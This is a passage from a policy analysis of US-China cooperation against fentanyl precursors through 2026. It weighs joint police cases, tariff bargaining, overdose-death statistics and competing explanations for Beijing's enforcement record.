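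A case the ministry announced on 10 September 2026 went further. In early May the American side passed on information about two Chinese nationals. Xinhua reported that Chinese police connected them to an existing investigation and arrested 21 suspects in Hebei and elsewhere in mid-August. The FBI was the American partner. American authorities had already arrested two US citizens who had allegedly bought the chemicals, made drugs from them and supplied inmates in federal and state prisons.

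The drugs were synthetic cannabinoids, not fentanyl, but the police had seized non-scheduled precursors. Beijing had told Washington for years that it could do little about people who sold non-scheduled chemicals. Now its police had arrested 21 people in a case built around such chemicals, about three months after receiving the American information. The charges are unclear and may rest on other conduct, and the arrests may not lead to convictions. If they do, it will be harder for Beijing to say that Chinese law prevents the same approach to fentanyl precursors.

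In return, China has been getting fugitives back from the United States. In April 2026 the United States sent back a Chinese drug fugitive, which Zha says was the first such return in recent years. Zha traces the difficulty over these requests to the "Goldfish case" of 1988, in which Chinese police stopped a shipment of heroin hidden inside dead ornamental goldfish. China sent one suspect to the United States to testify, and the suspect applied for asylum there and obtained it in 1990. By August 2026, American authorities had handed over two suspects that year, and China had returned an American wanted for violent crimes. Chinese and American police had also worked with the United Arab Emirates to break up nine fraud operations and arrest 276 people. China had listed fugitives ahead of drugs in its requests at Hangzhou in 2016, and returning them is a concession that American police can make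 without any change in policy on tariffs or Taiwan.

The total amount of Chinese enforcement is hard to judge from a few showcase cases. At a press conference in June, Wei Xiaojun, head of the ministry's narcotics bureau, said China had run several nationwide campaigns against the smuggling of precursors and other sensitive chemicals and had investigated a number of American leads. Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close counter-narcotics communication, cooperation* (2026), which reported his remarks, gives no count of arrests or convictions. The State Department's 2025 drug report had called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque". The new cases make it a little less opaque, but they do not show how many sellers the police leave alone.

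Despite joint work with Beijing, the Justice Department kept bringing its own cases rather than relying on Chinese courts. In May 2025 prosecutors unsealed charges against a Chinese company and three Chinese nationals over pill-making equipment. In September a grand jury indicted 22 Chinese nationals and four Chinese pharmaceutical companies, among others, for trafficking in substances that dealers mix with fentanyl. A similar indictment in March 2026 named six Chinese nationals and two companies. It added a charge of attempting to give material support to a foreign terrorist organisation, because the United States now classes the Mexican cartel involved, the Cártel del Golfo, as a terrorist group.

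### The position in late 2026

Trump sent Congress his annual drug determination for fiscal year 2027 on 15 September 2026, just over a week before Xi's visit. He again named China as one of 23 major drug-producing or transit countries, with the usual caveat about governments' efforts, according to The New Indian Express' *US lists India, China and Pakistan among 23 major drug transit* (2026). He found that only Afghanistan, Bolivia, Burma and Colombia had failed to make substantial efforts to meet their obligations, according to the Spanish text in Guarisma's *Determinación Presidencial sobre países narcotraficantes* (2026). Washington was still urging Beijing to act more aggressively on unregulated precursors. China put its two extra chemicals on the permit list a week after the determination.

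On 23 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the trade truce would run for another two months, until 10 January 2027. He wanted time to see "if we could do a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He said Beijing was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other agricultural products. After the summit, the two governments published lists of goods for tariff cuts, worth about $30 billion on each side, according to PBS News' *U.S. and China release product lists for tariff cuts after Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They had still not settled the plan in November.

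On 9 November China announced its half of the extension, which took effect the next day. Beijing kept a 24 percent tariff on American goods suspended and left a 10 percent tariff in place. Washington also extended its suspensions, including its suspension of export controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies. Ma (2026), *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who urged the United States to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.

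In a notice published on 3 December 2026, the White House extended for another year a national emergency over the global drug trade that Biden had declared in 2021, again calling trafficking an "unusual and extraordinary threat", according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026). That emergency also rests on IEEPA. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, a president can no longer use the law to impose tariffs, but he can still use it to freeze the assets of foreign traffickers and their suppliers.

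## Whether Chinese controls reduced American deaths

American overdose deaths began to fall in mid-2023, a few months before China resumed drug cooperation, and kept falling through the tariffs, the export permits and the joint police cases. In January 2026, six researchers suggested in the journal Science that Chinese action against precursor sellers might be one cause of the decline. Critics think the two merely coincided.

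### The fall in deaths

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes final death counts about a year after each year ends and provisional estimates in the meantime.

| Period | Deaths from all drugs | Deaths involving synthetic opioids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak twelve months | 112,418 (to August 2023) | 77,695 (to June 2023) | Provisional |
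| 2023 | 105,007 | 72,776 | Final |
| 2024 | 79,384 | 47,735 | Final |
| 2025 | 69,973 | 38,084 | Provisional |

Final calendar-year counts show that overdose deaths from all drugs peaked in 2022, at 107,941. The 2025 figures include an estimate of deaths not yet reported. Without it, the count for synthetic opioids is 37,393. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) gives the newest estimate for all drugs as 66,937 deaths in the twelve months to April 2026, about 40 percent below the peak. Even so, about a quarter of a million people have died of overdoses since the peak.

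The decline is almost entirely in deaths involving synthetic opioids. All other overdose deaths came to about 32,200 in 2023, 31,600 in 2024 and 31,900 in 2025. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, also find little change in deaths without fentanyl. They infer that the cause lies in the fentanyl market, in how people use the drug, or in the chance that a given exposure kills.

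The decline in overdose deaths has slowed since 2024 and varies by state. In 2025, deaths fell by at least 25 percent in five states, including New York and North Carolina, but rose by at least 10 percent in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado, according to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026).

### The evidence for a supply shock

The Science paper, by Kasey Vangelov, Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and three colleagues, is titled *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* A supply shock is a sudden drop in how much of a product reaches the market.

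In DEA tests of seized powder, average purity fell from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 11 percent by the end of 2024. Weaker powder should kill fewer people because the usual amount contains less fentanyl. Fentanyl seizures had also fallen 37 percent by the end of 2024, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026). The Trump administration's transfer of agents to immigration work came too late to explain a fall in 2024, though a drug enforcement official quoted in the report partly blamed it for the drop in seizures.

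The researchers also found that complaints of fentanyl shortages on Reddit rose in July 2023, spiked later that year and stayed high in 2024. These posts do not depend on police activity, though talk of a shortage can spread even when there is no shortage.

The argument that Chinese controls reduced American deaths relies heavily on a comparison with Canada. Criminals in Canada make most of the country's fentanyl, so events in Mexico or at the US border should have little effect on the supply there. Canada also has different drug policies. It has authorised many centres where people can take drugs under supervision, and it made naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, easier to obtain seven years before the United States did. Yet overdose deaths fell in both countries at around the same time, and their fentanyl supply chains have Chinese precursors in common.

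One objection is that the street price of fentanyl in the United States did not rise, although prices normally rise in a shortage. The Inter-American Dialogue reports that some researchers infer that demand also fell. But if the purity figures are right, the price per gram of pure fentanyl more than doubled, because buyers were paying the same price for powder with less than half as much fentanyl in it.

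### The link to China

The researchers are more confident that there was a supply shock than they are about its cause, which they describe as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Reuter, a co-author, makes the same distinction in his paper with Midgette. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, however, calls restrictions on precursors the most likely explanation.

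The most direct support comes from the DEA's 2025 threat assessment, which reported signs that many producers in Mexico were struggling to get some key precursors. Chinese enforcement also seems to have grown beyond the 25 company closures reported by mid-2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) quotes the Chinese embassy saying that China closed 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025 and removed about 160,000 advertisements. If the embassy's figure is right, the closures amount to nearly a fifth of the roughly 1,500 Chinese businesses that one research firm had linked to the trade. Liu describes a case from November 2024 in which China's Ministry of Public Security told American prosecutors that it had arrested people at an indicted company, Hubei Aoks, and dissolved the business.

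The main difficulty is timing, because deaths had started to fall by the summer of 2023, before the Woodside summit in November. Keith Humphreys, a co-author of the Science paper and a former White House drug adviser, suggests that China may have started its crackdown months before the agreement. Vanda Felbab-Brown doubts it, because relations were still tense and Beijing would have wanted to advertise any enforcement. The record supports her, since China was refusing all drug cooperation that summer and denouncing the arrest of two Amarvel employees.

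Those arrests suggest another possibility, which is that the first American charges against Chinese precursor companies, in June 2023, may have made other sellers wary of foreign customers. This is a guess, but it fits the date better than an unannounced Chinese campaign does.

The timing of Chinese action matches the later part of the decline better, since deaths fell fastest in 2024. But the measures in force for most of that year were warnings and closures, and some sellers said these stopped having much effect within weeks. China scheduled three more fentanyl precursors only on 1 September 2024, and by that month measured purity had already fallen to 11.2 percent. Scheduling may have helped keep the supply low afterwards, but it cannot have caused most of the drop in purity.

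Some companies still evade the controls. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some companies had left the business since 2023. The employee said their own company sold less than before, but that selling controlled chemicals to customers abroad, including in Mexico, was "not much trouble".

### Purity and deaths by region

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, checked the purity evidence by comparing the DEA's national figures with deaths in each of the four census regions. They began with the period before purity fell. Between July 2022 and September 2023, measured purity doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 percent. If purity was driving deaths, they should have risen. They did rise by 9 percent in the West, but they fell by 15 percent in the South, 20 percent in the Northeast and 45 percent in the Midwest.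 (These percentages compare single months, so their exact size means little.)

Dasgupta and colleagues also objected to the statistics, because any two things that rise and fall over the same years will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. The Science paper reported a correlation of 0.37 between fentanyl purity and deaths. Dasgupta and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.63, between deaths and consumer price inflation, which does not affect the drug's purity.

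The researchers removed the trend from each series and tested whether unexpected monthly changes in purity came with unexpected changes in deaths. They found no clear link in any region while purity was rising, though the West came closest. While purity was falling, they found a statistically significant link in the Northeast and the Midwest. Each percentage-point drop in purity went with 0.027 fewer deaths a month per 100,000 people in the Northeast and 0.021 fewer in the Midwest. If these links were causal, purity would account for a little over a third of the fall in deaths in those two regions, but the researchers suspect that even these links reflect a wider recovery after the pandemic.

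Their most damaging objection is that in 2023 and 2024 the DEA directed its testing towards wholesale seizures of at least 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy. The 2023 peak in measured purity may therefore partly reflect the change in sampling. This weakens both the Science paper's purity evidence and the regional test, because if purity did not really double before September 2023, we would not expect deaths to have risen with it. The regional test also covers only 15 months of rising purity and 12 of falling purity, so it could miss a real effect.

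Canadian data collected closer to the user suggest that potency affects deaths, but that the effect varies widely by place. In British Columbia, drug-checking services measured fentanyl concentrations by district. A rise of one percentage point was associated with 0.072 more drug deaths per 100,000 people, though some districts showed no link. In Toronto, opioid deaths peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, while purity stayed high until early 2024. The drop in purity therefore did not start the decline in deaths, though it may have sped it up.

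Urine tests avoid the problem with the DEA's samples. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) uses results from American patients in treatment for drug problems. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations fell by 38 percent in the Northeast, 34 percent in the Midwest and 65 percent in the South. In the West they fell by 59 percent up to the third quarter of 2024, then climbed to about 50 percent above their starting level. These figures show that exposure fell in every region in 2023 and 2024, at least among people in treatment. They do not prove a shortage, because the patients may have taken less fentanyl rather than weaker fentanyl.

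The reversal in the West, where deaths have risen in several states since late 2024, supports the link between potency and deaths. Tanz and colleagues connect it to a shift from counterfeit pills to powder, which is generally stronger. But Chinese controls alone cannot explain why exposure rose in one region while it fell in the others, because they apply equally to chemicals that end up as fentanyl in Phoenix or in Boston.

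### Other explanations

The main explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | When deaths should fall | Where they should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor shortage | Soon after supplies tighten and stocks run out | Wherever producers rely on the same precursors, including Canada |
| Naloxone | Gradually, as more people carry it | Places that distribute the most |
| Treatment | Gradually, as more patients enrol | Places that expand treatment |
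| Fewer people at risk | Over several years | First in the East, where fentanyl arrived first |
| Changed drug use | As habits change | First where xylazine spread or smoking replaced injection |
| Conflict within the Sinaloa cartel | After September 2024 | The United States but not Canada |

US regulators approved naloxone for sale without a prescription in March 2023, but the over-the-counter version did not reach pharmacy shelves until September, after deaths had begun to fall. If naloxone were the main cause of the decline, people would have kept overdosing at the same rate but survived more often. Midgette and Reuter found that ambulance call-outs involving naloxone fell by 25 to 30 percent between 2022 and 2025. The share of patients who had received the drug before the ambulance arrived rose only from 16 to 20 percent. Ambulance records miss overdoses that friends reverse without calling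 for help, so these figures may understate naloxone's effect, but overdoses seem to have become less common.

The evidence that more treatment reduced deaths is weaker. In December 2022 Congress abolished a special licence that doctors had needed to prescribe buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction. The number of monthly prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 over the following year, but the number of patients barely changed. Midgette and Reuter also found no increase in admissions for opioid treatment.

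The number of people at risk of a fatal overdose has probably fallen, because fentanyl killed 403,000 Americans between 2015 and 2023 and fewer young people seem to be starting to use it. Overdose death rates fell most among younger age groups in 2024, according to CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026). In the model in *Structural Drivers of the Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths in the US*, a shrinking population at risk and a levelling death rate are enough to produce the decline in deaths.

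However, users dying can't easily explain so fast a decline on its own. A government survey estimated that 816,000 people used fentanyl in 2023, which Midgette and Reuter consider far too low. Even if that figure were right and there were no new users, two years of deaths at the 2022 rate would have shrunk the number of users by only about a sixth, while fentanyl deaths halved. The explanation is more plausible if the people who died were at much higher risk than those who survived.

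Another version attributes the rise and fall in deaths to the pandemic. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who had earlier shown that American overdose deaths followed an exponential curve for decades, argue that the pandemic pushed deaths above the curve and that they have now returned to it. But Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026), in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve*, found that deaths in 2024 were well below it. *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026), which shares three authors with the Science paper, adds that the decline began well after lockdowns ended and lasted two years. Deaths without synthetic opioids also stayed flat, although a general social recovery should have reduced them too.

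Drug use has become less dangerous in some ways. By 2022 smoking had overtaken injection as the most commonly recorded method in overdose deaths, and several studies suggest it is less risky, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Why Overdose Deaths Are Falling*. Dealers have also added xylazine, a veterinary tranquilliser, to more of their fentanyl powder, and the share containing it rose from about 20 percent in early 2022 to almost 40 percent within two years. Xylazine causes severe wounds and puts users to sleep, and many respond by taking less. In one study, 46 of 52 people interviewed in two Midwestern cities said they had cut down, changed how they took the drug or stopped. Xylazine spread roughly from east to west, as the decline in deaths did, but most of the evidence that it changed behaviour comes from interviews.

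The Sinaloa cartel's internal war began around September 2024, more than a year after American deaths started to fall. The war and the Mexican government's recent arrests and seizures may have prolonged the shortage, but neither can have started the decline in deaths or explain the one in Canada.

Several of these causes probably worked together. Dasgupta counts 45 states where the death rate peaked before mid-2023, including eight where it peaked as early as 2020. A shock in 2023 cannot explain those early peaks, but gradual changes in who uses fentanyl, and how, might. Midgette and Reuter point out that in mid-2023 the decline sped up in states already past their peak and began in states where deaths were still rising. A sudden change in supply would explain both shifts better than any of the other causes listed.

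### Substitution and the prospect of Indian supply

Earlier precursor controls give little reason to expect a lasting shortage. After China controlled its first two fentanyl precursors in February 2018, producers soon developed substitutes. Overdose deaths fell slightly in 2018, then rose to 92,000 in 2020. Many other things changed in those years, but the controls did not stop producers from expanding.

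When China scheduled three more precursors in 2024, sellers were already turning to alternatives. Baldwin, a former DEA attaché in Beijing, describes the same pattern in *What Will It Take for the US and China to Slow Fentanyl* and warns that replacement drugs are often more potent. But this time, deaths kept falling nationally for at least another year and a half. "Why the heck haven't they been able to figure out another source?" Caulkins asked about the traffickers, calling it a puzzle.

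India, which American intelligence agencies already name as a source, is the obvious candidate to replace Chinese suppliers. A Cato Institute commentary argues that a Chinese crackdown means more business for dealers in India, Myanmar and elsewhere. That is plausible, but little public evidence shows how much Indian companies sell or whether their share has grown since 2023. If they could easily have replaced the Chinese sellers, the fentanyl supply should have recovered across the United States by now. The stronger fentanyl in the western states might be an early sign of new suppliers, but urine tests cannot show where the precursors came from.

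Traffickers could also switch from fentanyl to nitazenes, which need different precursors and are appearing more often in toxicology tests. China has controlled nitazenes as a class, but successful controls on fentanyl precursors would still give producers a reason to switch.

Past controls have therefore generally disrupted supply only briefly, and Felbab-Brown has warned that the present fall in deaths could be temporary too (Oladipo, 2026, *Expert says drop in US fentanyl deaths could be temporary*). But this is a weak argument against controls, because a shortage that lasts a year saves lives in that year, and some of the people who survive will stop using fentanyl before supplies recover.

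### What cooperation may be worth

Chinese measures probably did not start the fall in American deaths, but they may have deepened it in 2024 and helped keep deaths down since. There is good evidence that fentanyl exposure dropped, but the evidence that Beijing caused the drop comes mainly from the Canadian comparison and the DEA's reports of precursor shortages.

Even a modest Chinese contribution to the fall in American deaths would be valuable. Deaths involving synthetic opioids fell by about 25,000 between 2023 and 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-four chance that Chinese action caused a fifth of that fall. The expected saving is then about 1,250 lives in a single year. Washington's main concession at Woodside, delisting the forensic institute, did real harm to its human rights policy, but few public health programmes save so many people with so little sacrifice.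 A larger concession, such as a tariff cut or looser technology controls, would need better evidence to justify it.

Until 2017 the DEA gave researchers detailed data on the price and purity of the drugs it seized or bought undercover. Midgette and Reuter want the programme restored. With those data, researchers could check whether fentanyl becomes scarcer after each new Chinese control, and for how long.

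## How well unequal threat perception explains the record

Even a small Chinese contribution to the fall in American deaths was valuable, so Washington has good reason to ask what would produce a larger one. That depends on why Beijing has cooperated at some times and not at others. One simple explanation is unequal threat perception, the idea that because fentanyl kills Americans and very few Chinese, Beijing acts only when it gets something else in return. Other explanations are Chinese strategy, American pressure, the size of China's chemical industry and deliberate state policy.

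### An illustrative bargaining model

The numbers in this model are made up, and only their order matters. Suppose a year of serious enforcement against precursor sellers benefits Washington by 100 and Beijing by 2, but also harms Beijing by 10 through inspections, lost exports and friction with local officials. The two governments combined would be 92 better off, but Beijing would be 8 worse off, so it does nothing unless Washington adds a benefit worth more than 8 to Beijing, such as a tariff cut. Washington would gain from any deal in which it gives up less than 100, so there should be many deals that benefit both governments.

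If Washington withdraws the benefit, Beijing stops cooperating. One-off concessions therefore give Washington little lasting leverage. Once the Commerce Department had taken the forensic institute off its blacklist, Beijing had that benefit whether or not it kept enforcing, unless Washington was prepared to relist the institute. Beijing runs a similar risk when it makes a permanent rule, because Washington then has less reason to keep providing benefits.

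Beijing also does best by choosing measures that are easy to carry out and easy to see. Suppose that adding a chemical to a control list imposes a burden of 1 on Beijing, while real enforcement imposes a burden of 10 and brings it a benefit of 2. Washington can read the list but cannot observe Chinese inspections, so it gives a concession worth 5 for either one. Beijing then gains 4 from the listing but loses 3 from real enforcement. Some listings may be so easy that a slightly better reputation is reason enough to make them, which would explain why China banned carfentanil in 2017 with no apparent concession.

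Suppose that fentanyl were killing enough people in China to make enforcement worth 40 to Beijing. Beijing would gain 30 by acting alone, so nobody would need to offer it anything. A threat to stop enforcing would also be hard to believe. Beijing can use drug enforcement as a bargaining chip only because it can do without that enforcement.

Whether Beijing acts therefore depends less on the gap between 100 and 2 than on whether its own benefit exceeds its cost. If enforcement cost Beijing 1, it would act even though Washington cared fifty times as much. At the original cost, Chinese officials would still do nothing if new evidence convinced them that fentanyl was three times as dangerous to China as they had thought, because their benefit would rise only from 2 to 6.

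The figure for Washington may be too high. Liu points out that the Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid in early 2025 temporarily halted State Department programmes in Mexico against precursors and drug laboratories. Trump imposed the fentanyl tariff around the same time. *China's Role in the Fentanyl Crisis* (Yates 2026), testimony by a fellow of the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that Beijing does not believe fentanyl is a meaningful priority for Washington. If so, Beijing would expect Washington to accept modest results.

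Unequal threat perception is a loose enough model to explain almost anything after the event. If Beijing acts without getting anything in return, the model's defenders can say the action required little sacrifice, and if the action clearly required a lot, they can attribute it to a hidden reward. But the model would be hard to defend if Beijing prosecuted precursor sellers year after year, or made exporters check their customers, and got nothing for it.

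### Cooperation as a bargaining tool

Vanda Felbab-Brown's explanation comes closest to the model. In her March 2023 testimony, published by Brookings, she argued that China uses police cooperation to pursue other ends, with Australia as well as the United States. In her account, China lost interest in helping Washington when the 2019 class-wide rule failed to bring the rewards China had expected.

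Her account explains the timing of the 2022 suspension, which had nothing to do with drugs. Her forecast was less accurate. In the same testimony, she saw little prospect of better cooperation without a significant warming of relations, and she thought sanctions and indictments were unlikely to change that. China resumed cooperation eight months later, after a summer of US sanctions and indictments. In her 2024 testimony, published by the Brookings Institution, she partly credited American pressure.

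China's dealings with Mexico suggest that rivalry with the United States only partly explains its record on fentanyl precursors. Felbab-Brown describes police cooperation between China and Mexico as minimal and says China told Mexico that Mexican customs officers should stop the chemicals. Beijing had no obvious reason to punish Mexico, which is not a strategic rival, but it also had little at stake. The comparison is imperfect because Mexico's president was denying in 2023 that anyone made fentanyl there, which left him poorly placed to demand Chinese help.

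### Goodwill and American pressure

Chinese officials say they did Washington a favour and were treated badly in return. The record partly supports them. The United States blacklisted the forensic institute a year after the class-wide rule took effect, and it imposed the fentanyl tariff five months after China scheduled three more precursors. An official in Beijing who had argued for helping the Americans would have found it hard to argue for it again.

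Low exposure also helps explain why China frames its cooperation as a favour. The Star's *China is subsidising global fentanyl supply, says report by US congressional panel* (2024) quotes a Chinese representative's reply to congressional criticism: "There is no fentanyl problem in China." It also reports the claim that past Chinese measures had shown "sincerity". People who think they are doing a favour expect thanks, and feel entitled to stop if they don't get it. Shortly before the Busan meeting in 2025, China's foreign ministry said Washington should "create the necessary conditions" for cooperation.

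To outside observers, Chinese goodwill that depends on tariffs and Taiwan looks much like bargaining. The two explanations differ mainly over the effect of pressure, which should make China less willing to help if its cooperation depends on goodwill. But China resumed cooperation in 2023 after a series of US indictments and sanctions, and it adopted export permits in 2025 after months of tariffs. Pressure may well have caused resentment, but it did not reliably reduce cooperation.

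Zha is more critical of both governments than Chinese officials are. He argues that neither country is justified in holding the other responsible, whether for negligence or for intent, and that cooperation should stay the same whatever happens in trade. He has also written that China should crack down on illicit fentanyl whatever American politicians say. By that standard, Beijing's suspension of cooperation in 2022 was as much a mistake as Trump's tariff. This is mainly policy advice, but he supports it with some history. The two countries began posting drug liaison officers in each other's embassies in the early 1990s, and for years their drug agencies worked together while few politicians paid attention. Cooperation became harder once fentanyl deaths made the subject politically useful to presidents.

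### How much Beijing controls

Perhaps Beijing wants to stop the sellers but can't. Liu says they look like ordinary exporters, with websites, product lists and sales staff, in an industry that also supplies makers of plastics, textiles and electronics. Felbab-Brown estimates that all the precursors for fentanyl and other synthetic opioids are probably worth only tens of millions of dollars. That is small enough to be hard to notice in China's chemical trade. She adds that provinces have developed their own forms of illegal protection for businesses, and that companies often appoint former party officials to their boards. In her view, Beijing neither organises this protection nor openly tolerates it.

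Yates finds the excuse hard to believe from the world's most comprehensive surveillance state, and concludes that the inaction must be "by choice rather than coincidence". Surveillance alone is weak evidence, since street cameras don't show what a powder will be used for. *The CCP's Role in the Fentanyl Crisis* (2024), a bipartisan report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), offers better evidence. The committee found that Chinese censors block content about domestic drug sales, using triggers such as "fentanyl" combined with "cash on delivery", but have no similar triggers for exports. It also says that Chinese officials privately admitted that selling unlisted chemicals to traffickers was already illegal, but publicly denied it until November 2023.

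The committee also makes too much of the fentanyl shortage in the United States in early 2020, when China locked down Wuhan and other cities. It writes that Washington had accidentally found an "off switch". The shortage is good evidence that Mexican producers depended on Chinese suppliers, but shutting down whole cities doesn't show that China could identify a few guilty companies among thousands.

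Weak control can't be the whole explanation, because enforcement has changed with the state of relations. Beijing openly chose to stop cooperating in 2022, and after the Woodside summit its warnings halted some sales for about six weeks. It seems able to frighten the industry briefly but not to supervise it for years at an acceptable cost. Weak control is therefore part of the reason the cost in the model is 10 rather than 1. Most of that cost comes from inspecting all the other firms, because the precursor trade that would be lost is tiny.

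### The case for state complicity

The Select Committee went further and accused the Chinese government of subsidising the trade. Its main evidence is tax refunds. China charges value-added tax (VAT) at each stage of production and refunds some or all of it on exports, at rates officials set for each type of product. The committee obtained lists from 2018 onwards showing refunds on at least 17 illegal drugs with no legitimate use, including 14 variants of fentanyl. By 2020 the rate had reached 13 percent, the highest available. In 2024 the committee found a government database that still listed full refunds on fentanyl-type drugs, which China had outlawed as a class in 2019, and on two precursors it had scheduled in 2018.

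Michigan Public (2024) notes that drug policy experts already knew many of the findings, in part from Ben Westhoff's 2019 book *Fentanyl, Inc.* According to the committee, foreigners lost access to the original database after the book appeared. The refunds are therefore less likely to have been an oversight, because someone in the Chinese government evidently knew they were embarrassing and kept them anyway.

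Still, many countries refund VAT on exports, and a full refund only returns tax the exporter has already paid. It mainly gives the exporter an advantage over other Chinese exporters, many of whom get only a partial refund. More importantly, the lists show that a refund was available but not whether anyone collected it, and the Chinese government has not disclosed how much it paid. Traffickers who label a package of fentanyl as something else, such as dog food, cannot claim the fentanyl refund for it.

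The committee looked for an effect on sales. On seven e-commerce sites, one synthetic cannabinoid that qualified for the refund had 10 to 20 times as many offers as most similar drugs that did not. The committee acknowledges that the sample was small, and the drug may simply have been more popular.

The refunds are more damaging as evidence of neglect. To claim a refund, a company has to state what it exported and how much, so the tax authorities would have signed records identifying at least some sellers. Chinese officials had often told Washington that they could not identify the companies involved. The senior American officials the committee consulted said that Beijing had never mentioned these records, and the committee found no sign that Chinese police had used them.

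Its other evidence concerns local and state bodies:

- A state prison in Hebei was the sole owner of Yafeng, a chemical company that advertised a banned opioid and other illegal drugs online and guaranteed that its shipments would clear customs.
- Gaosheng, which sold fentanyl variants and other illegal drugs, described itself in internal files as wholly state-owned, and local officials visited it and praised its contribution to the economy.
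- In 2023 a district of Shanghai included a company that openly advertised fentanyl products in a scheme to support exports.

These cases are hard to excuse, and they show that some sellers had owners or friends in government. But they fit Felbab-Brown's account of local officials pursuing economic growth at least as well as they fit a plan made in Beijing.

At a House hearing in June 2026, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Young Kim, alleged such a plan, calling the trade a "state-sponsored trafficking network" and saying that the party "sees strategic value in Americans suffering" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *East Asia and the Pacific Subcommittee Chairwoman Kim Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). She repeated the committee's findings on refunds and ownership, and added that China had arrested none of the fentanyl traffickers whom American prosecutors had indicted that March. None of this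 establishes a motive. The State Department has said it has no evidence that Beijing deliberately directs drugs to the United States, and a government that wanted more Americans to die would have had little reason to permanently outlaw the whole fentanyl class.

The committee's own work supports indifference as an explanation better than malice. It reports that Chinese police aggressively prosecute drug trafficking inside China but largely leave exports alone. The police force, the internet and most of the laws are the same in both cases, and the main difference is who gets hurt. This is probably the best piece of evidence for unequal threat perception, although export cases are also harder to prove because the buyers and much of the evidence are abroad.

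Yates, who testified at the same hearing, came close to saying this. In Yates's view, fentanyl is not a meaningful priority for Beijing, which does just enough to avoid heavier penalties. Yates wants Washington to threaten China's access to American consumers, American finance and imported energy. As a precedent, Yates cites the mid-2000s, when the United States used money-laundering measures against banks in China to get Beijing to press North Korea into nuclear talks. In the model, a threatened penalty worth more than 8 works as well as a reward of the same size. In practice, Beijing can retaliate, as it did against American farmers in 2025, and Washington has to weigh that harm before making a threat.

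### Testing the explanations

In the same month, Liu more cautiously described China to Congress as a "conditional partner". In Liu's account, China moves quickly when leaders put fentanyl high on the diplomatic agenda, but a new list is only "the first test". Liu finds little public evidence that the lists lead to refused export licences, customs seizures, prosecutions and blocked payments. Liu sees the problem as how China governs its supply chains, and holds Beijing responsible for policing the trade whether or not it directs it.

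| Explanation | What it predicts | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal threat perception alone | Little costly enforcement at any time | Few prosecutions of precursor sellers in any period | Cannot say why policy changed in 2019, 2022, 2023, 2025 or 2026 |
| The bargaining model | Action when linked benefits are large enough, and a halt when they end | The 2019 rule after a tariff truce, the 2023 return and the permits of late 2025 | New listings in mid-2025, before any tariff cut, and in 2026, after the tariff had gone |
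| Strategic tool | Cooperation rises and falls with the whole relationship | 2019, 2022 and 2023 | Mid-2025, when China scheduled precursors during a trade war |
| Damaged goodwill | Pressure reduces cooperation and concessions restore it | The decline after 2019 and the return after the 2023 delisting | The 2023 return also followed indictments, and the 2025 permits followed tariffs |
| Weak control | Poor enforcement whatever the leaders agree | Sellers' return within weeks of the 2023 summit | Beijing's deliberate suspension in 2022 |
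| State complicity | Promises that do not restrict the trade | Tax refunds still on offer after the 2023 deal | The permanent controls of 2019 and 2025, and the arrests of 2026 |
| Conditional partner | Quick new rules when fentanyl is high on the agenda, and slower enforcement | All five years, broadly | Too vague about the conditions for any of the five years to contradict it |

Unequal threat perception doesn't explain the timing of the turning points, because fentanyl did little harm in China in both 2019 and 2026, while Beijing's policy changed five times. Linkage explains most of the timing. Unequal threat perception can explain why Beijing needed some other reason to act each time, and why it preferred control lists to years of inspections.

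Events in 2025 and 2026 also fit linkage poorly. China scheduled the last internationally controlled fentanyl precursors in June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, while the tariff was still in force, and it kept adding to the export permit list after the tariff ended. A defender of the model would reply that China gave up little by taking these measures and may have been trying to head off new tariffs.

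That reply is reasonable, but it means the model can be tested only on burdensome enforcement, and there are few such cases. The 21 arrests of August 2026 are the most interesting because they involved non-scheduled precursors and came six months after the fentanyl tariff ended, but they also came a month before Xi's visit to Washington. If similar cases continue through a period with no summit or tariff threat, the model will look wrong, and Zha's hope that drug cooperation can become ordinary police work will look better founded.

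### Drugs from Myanmar and Laos

Under the model, China should also act without a reward when drugs threaten its own people. Myanmar and Laos, which both border China, provide a test. Together with Thailand, they form the Golden Triangle, one of the world's main drug-producing regions. Zha writes that opium trafficking from there into China revived in the early 1980s. China's registered drug users rose from 860,000 in 2000 to 2.47 million in 2016. Some of the drugs made in Myanmar with Chinese chemicals can come back across the border.

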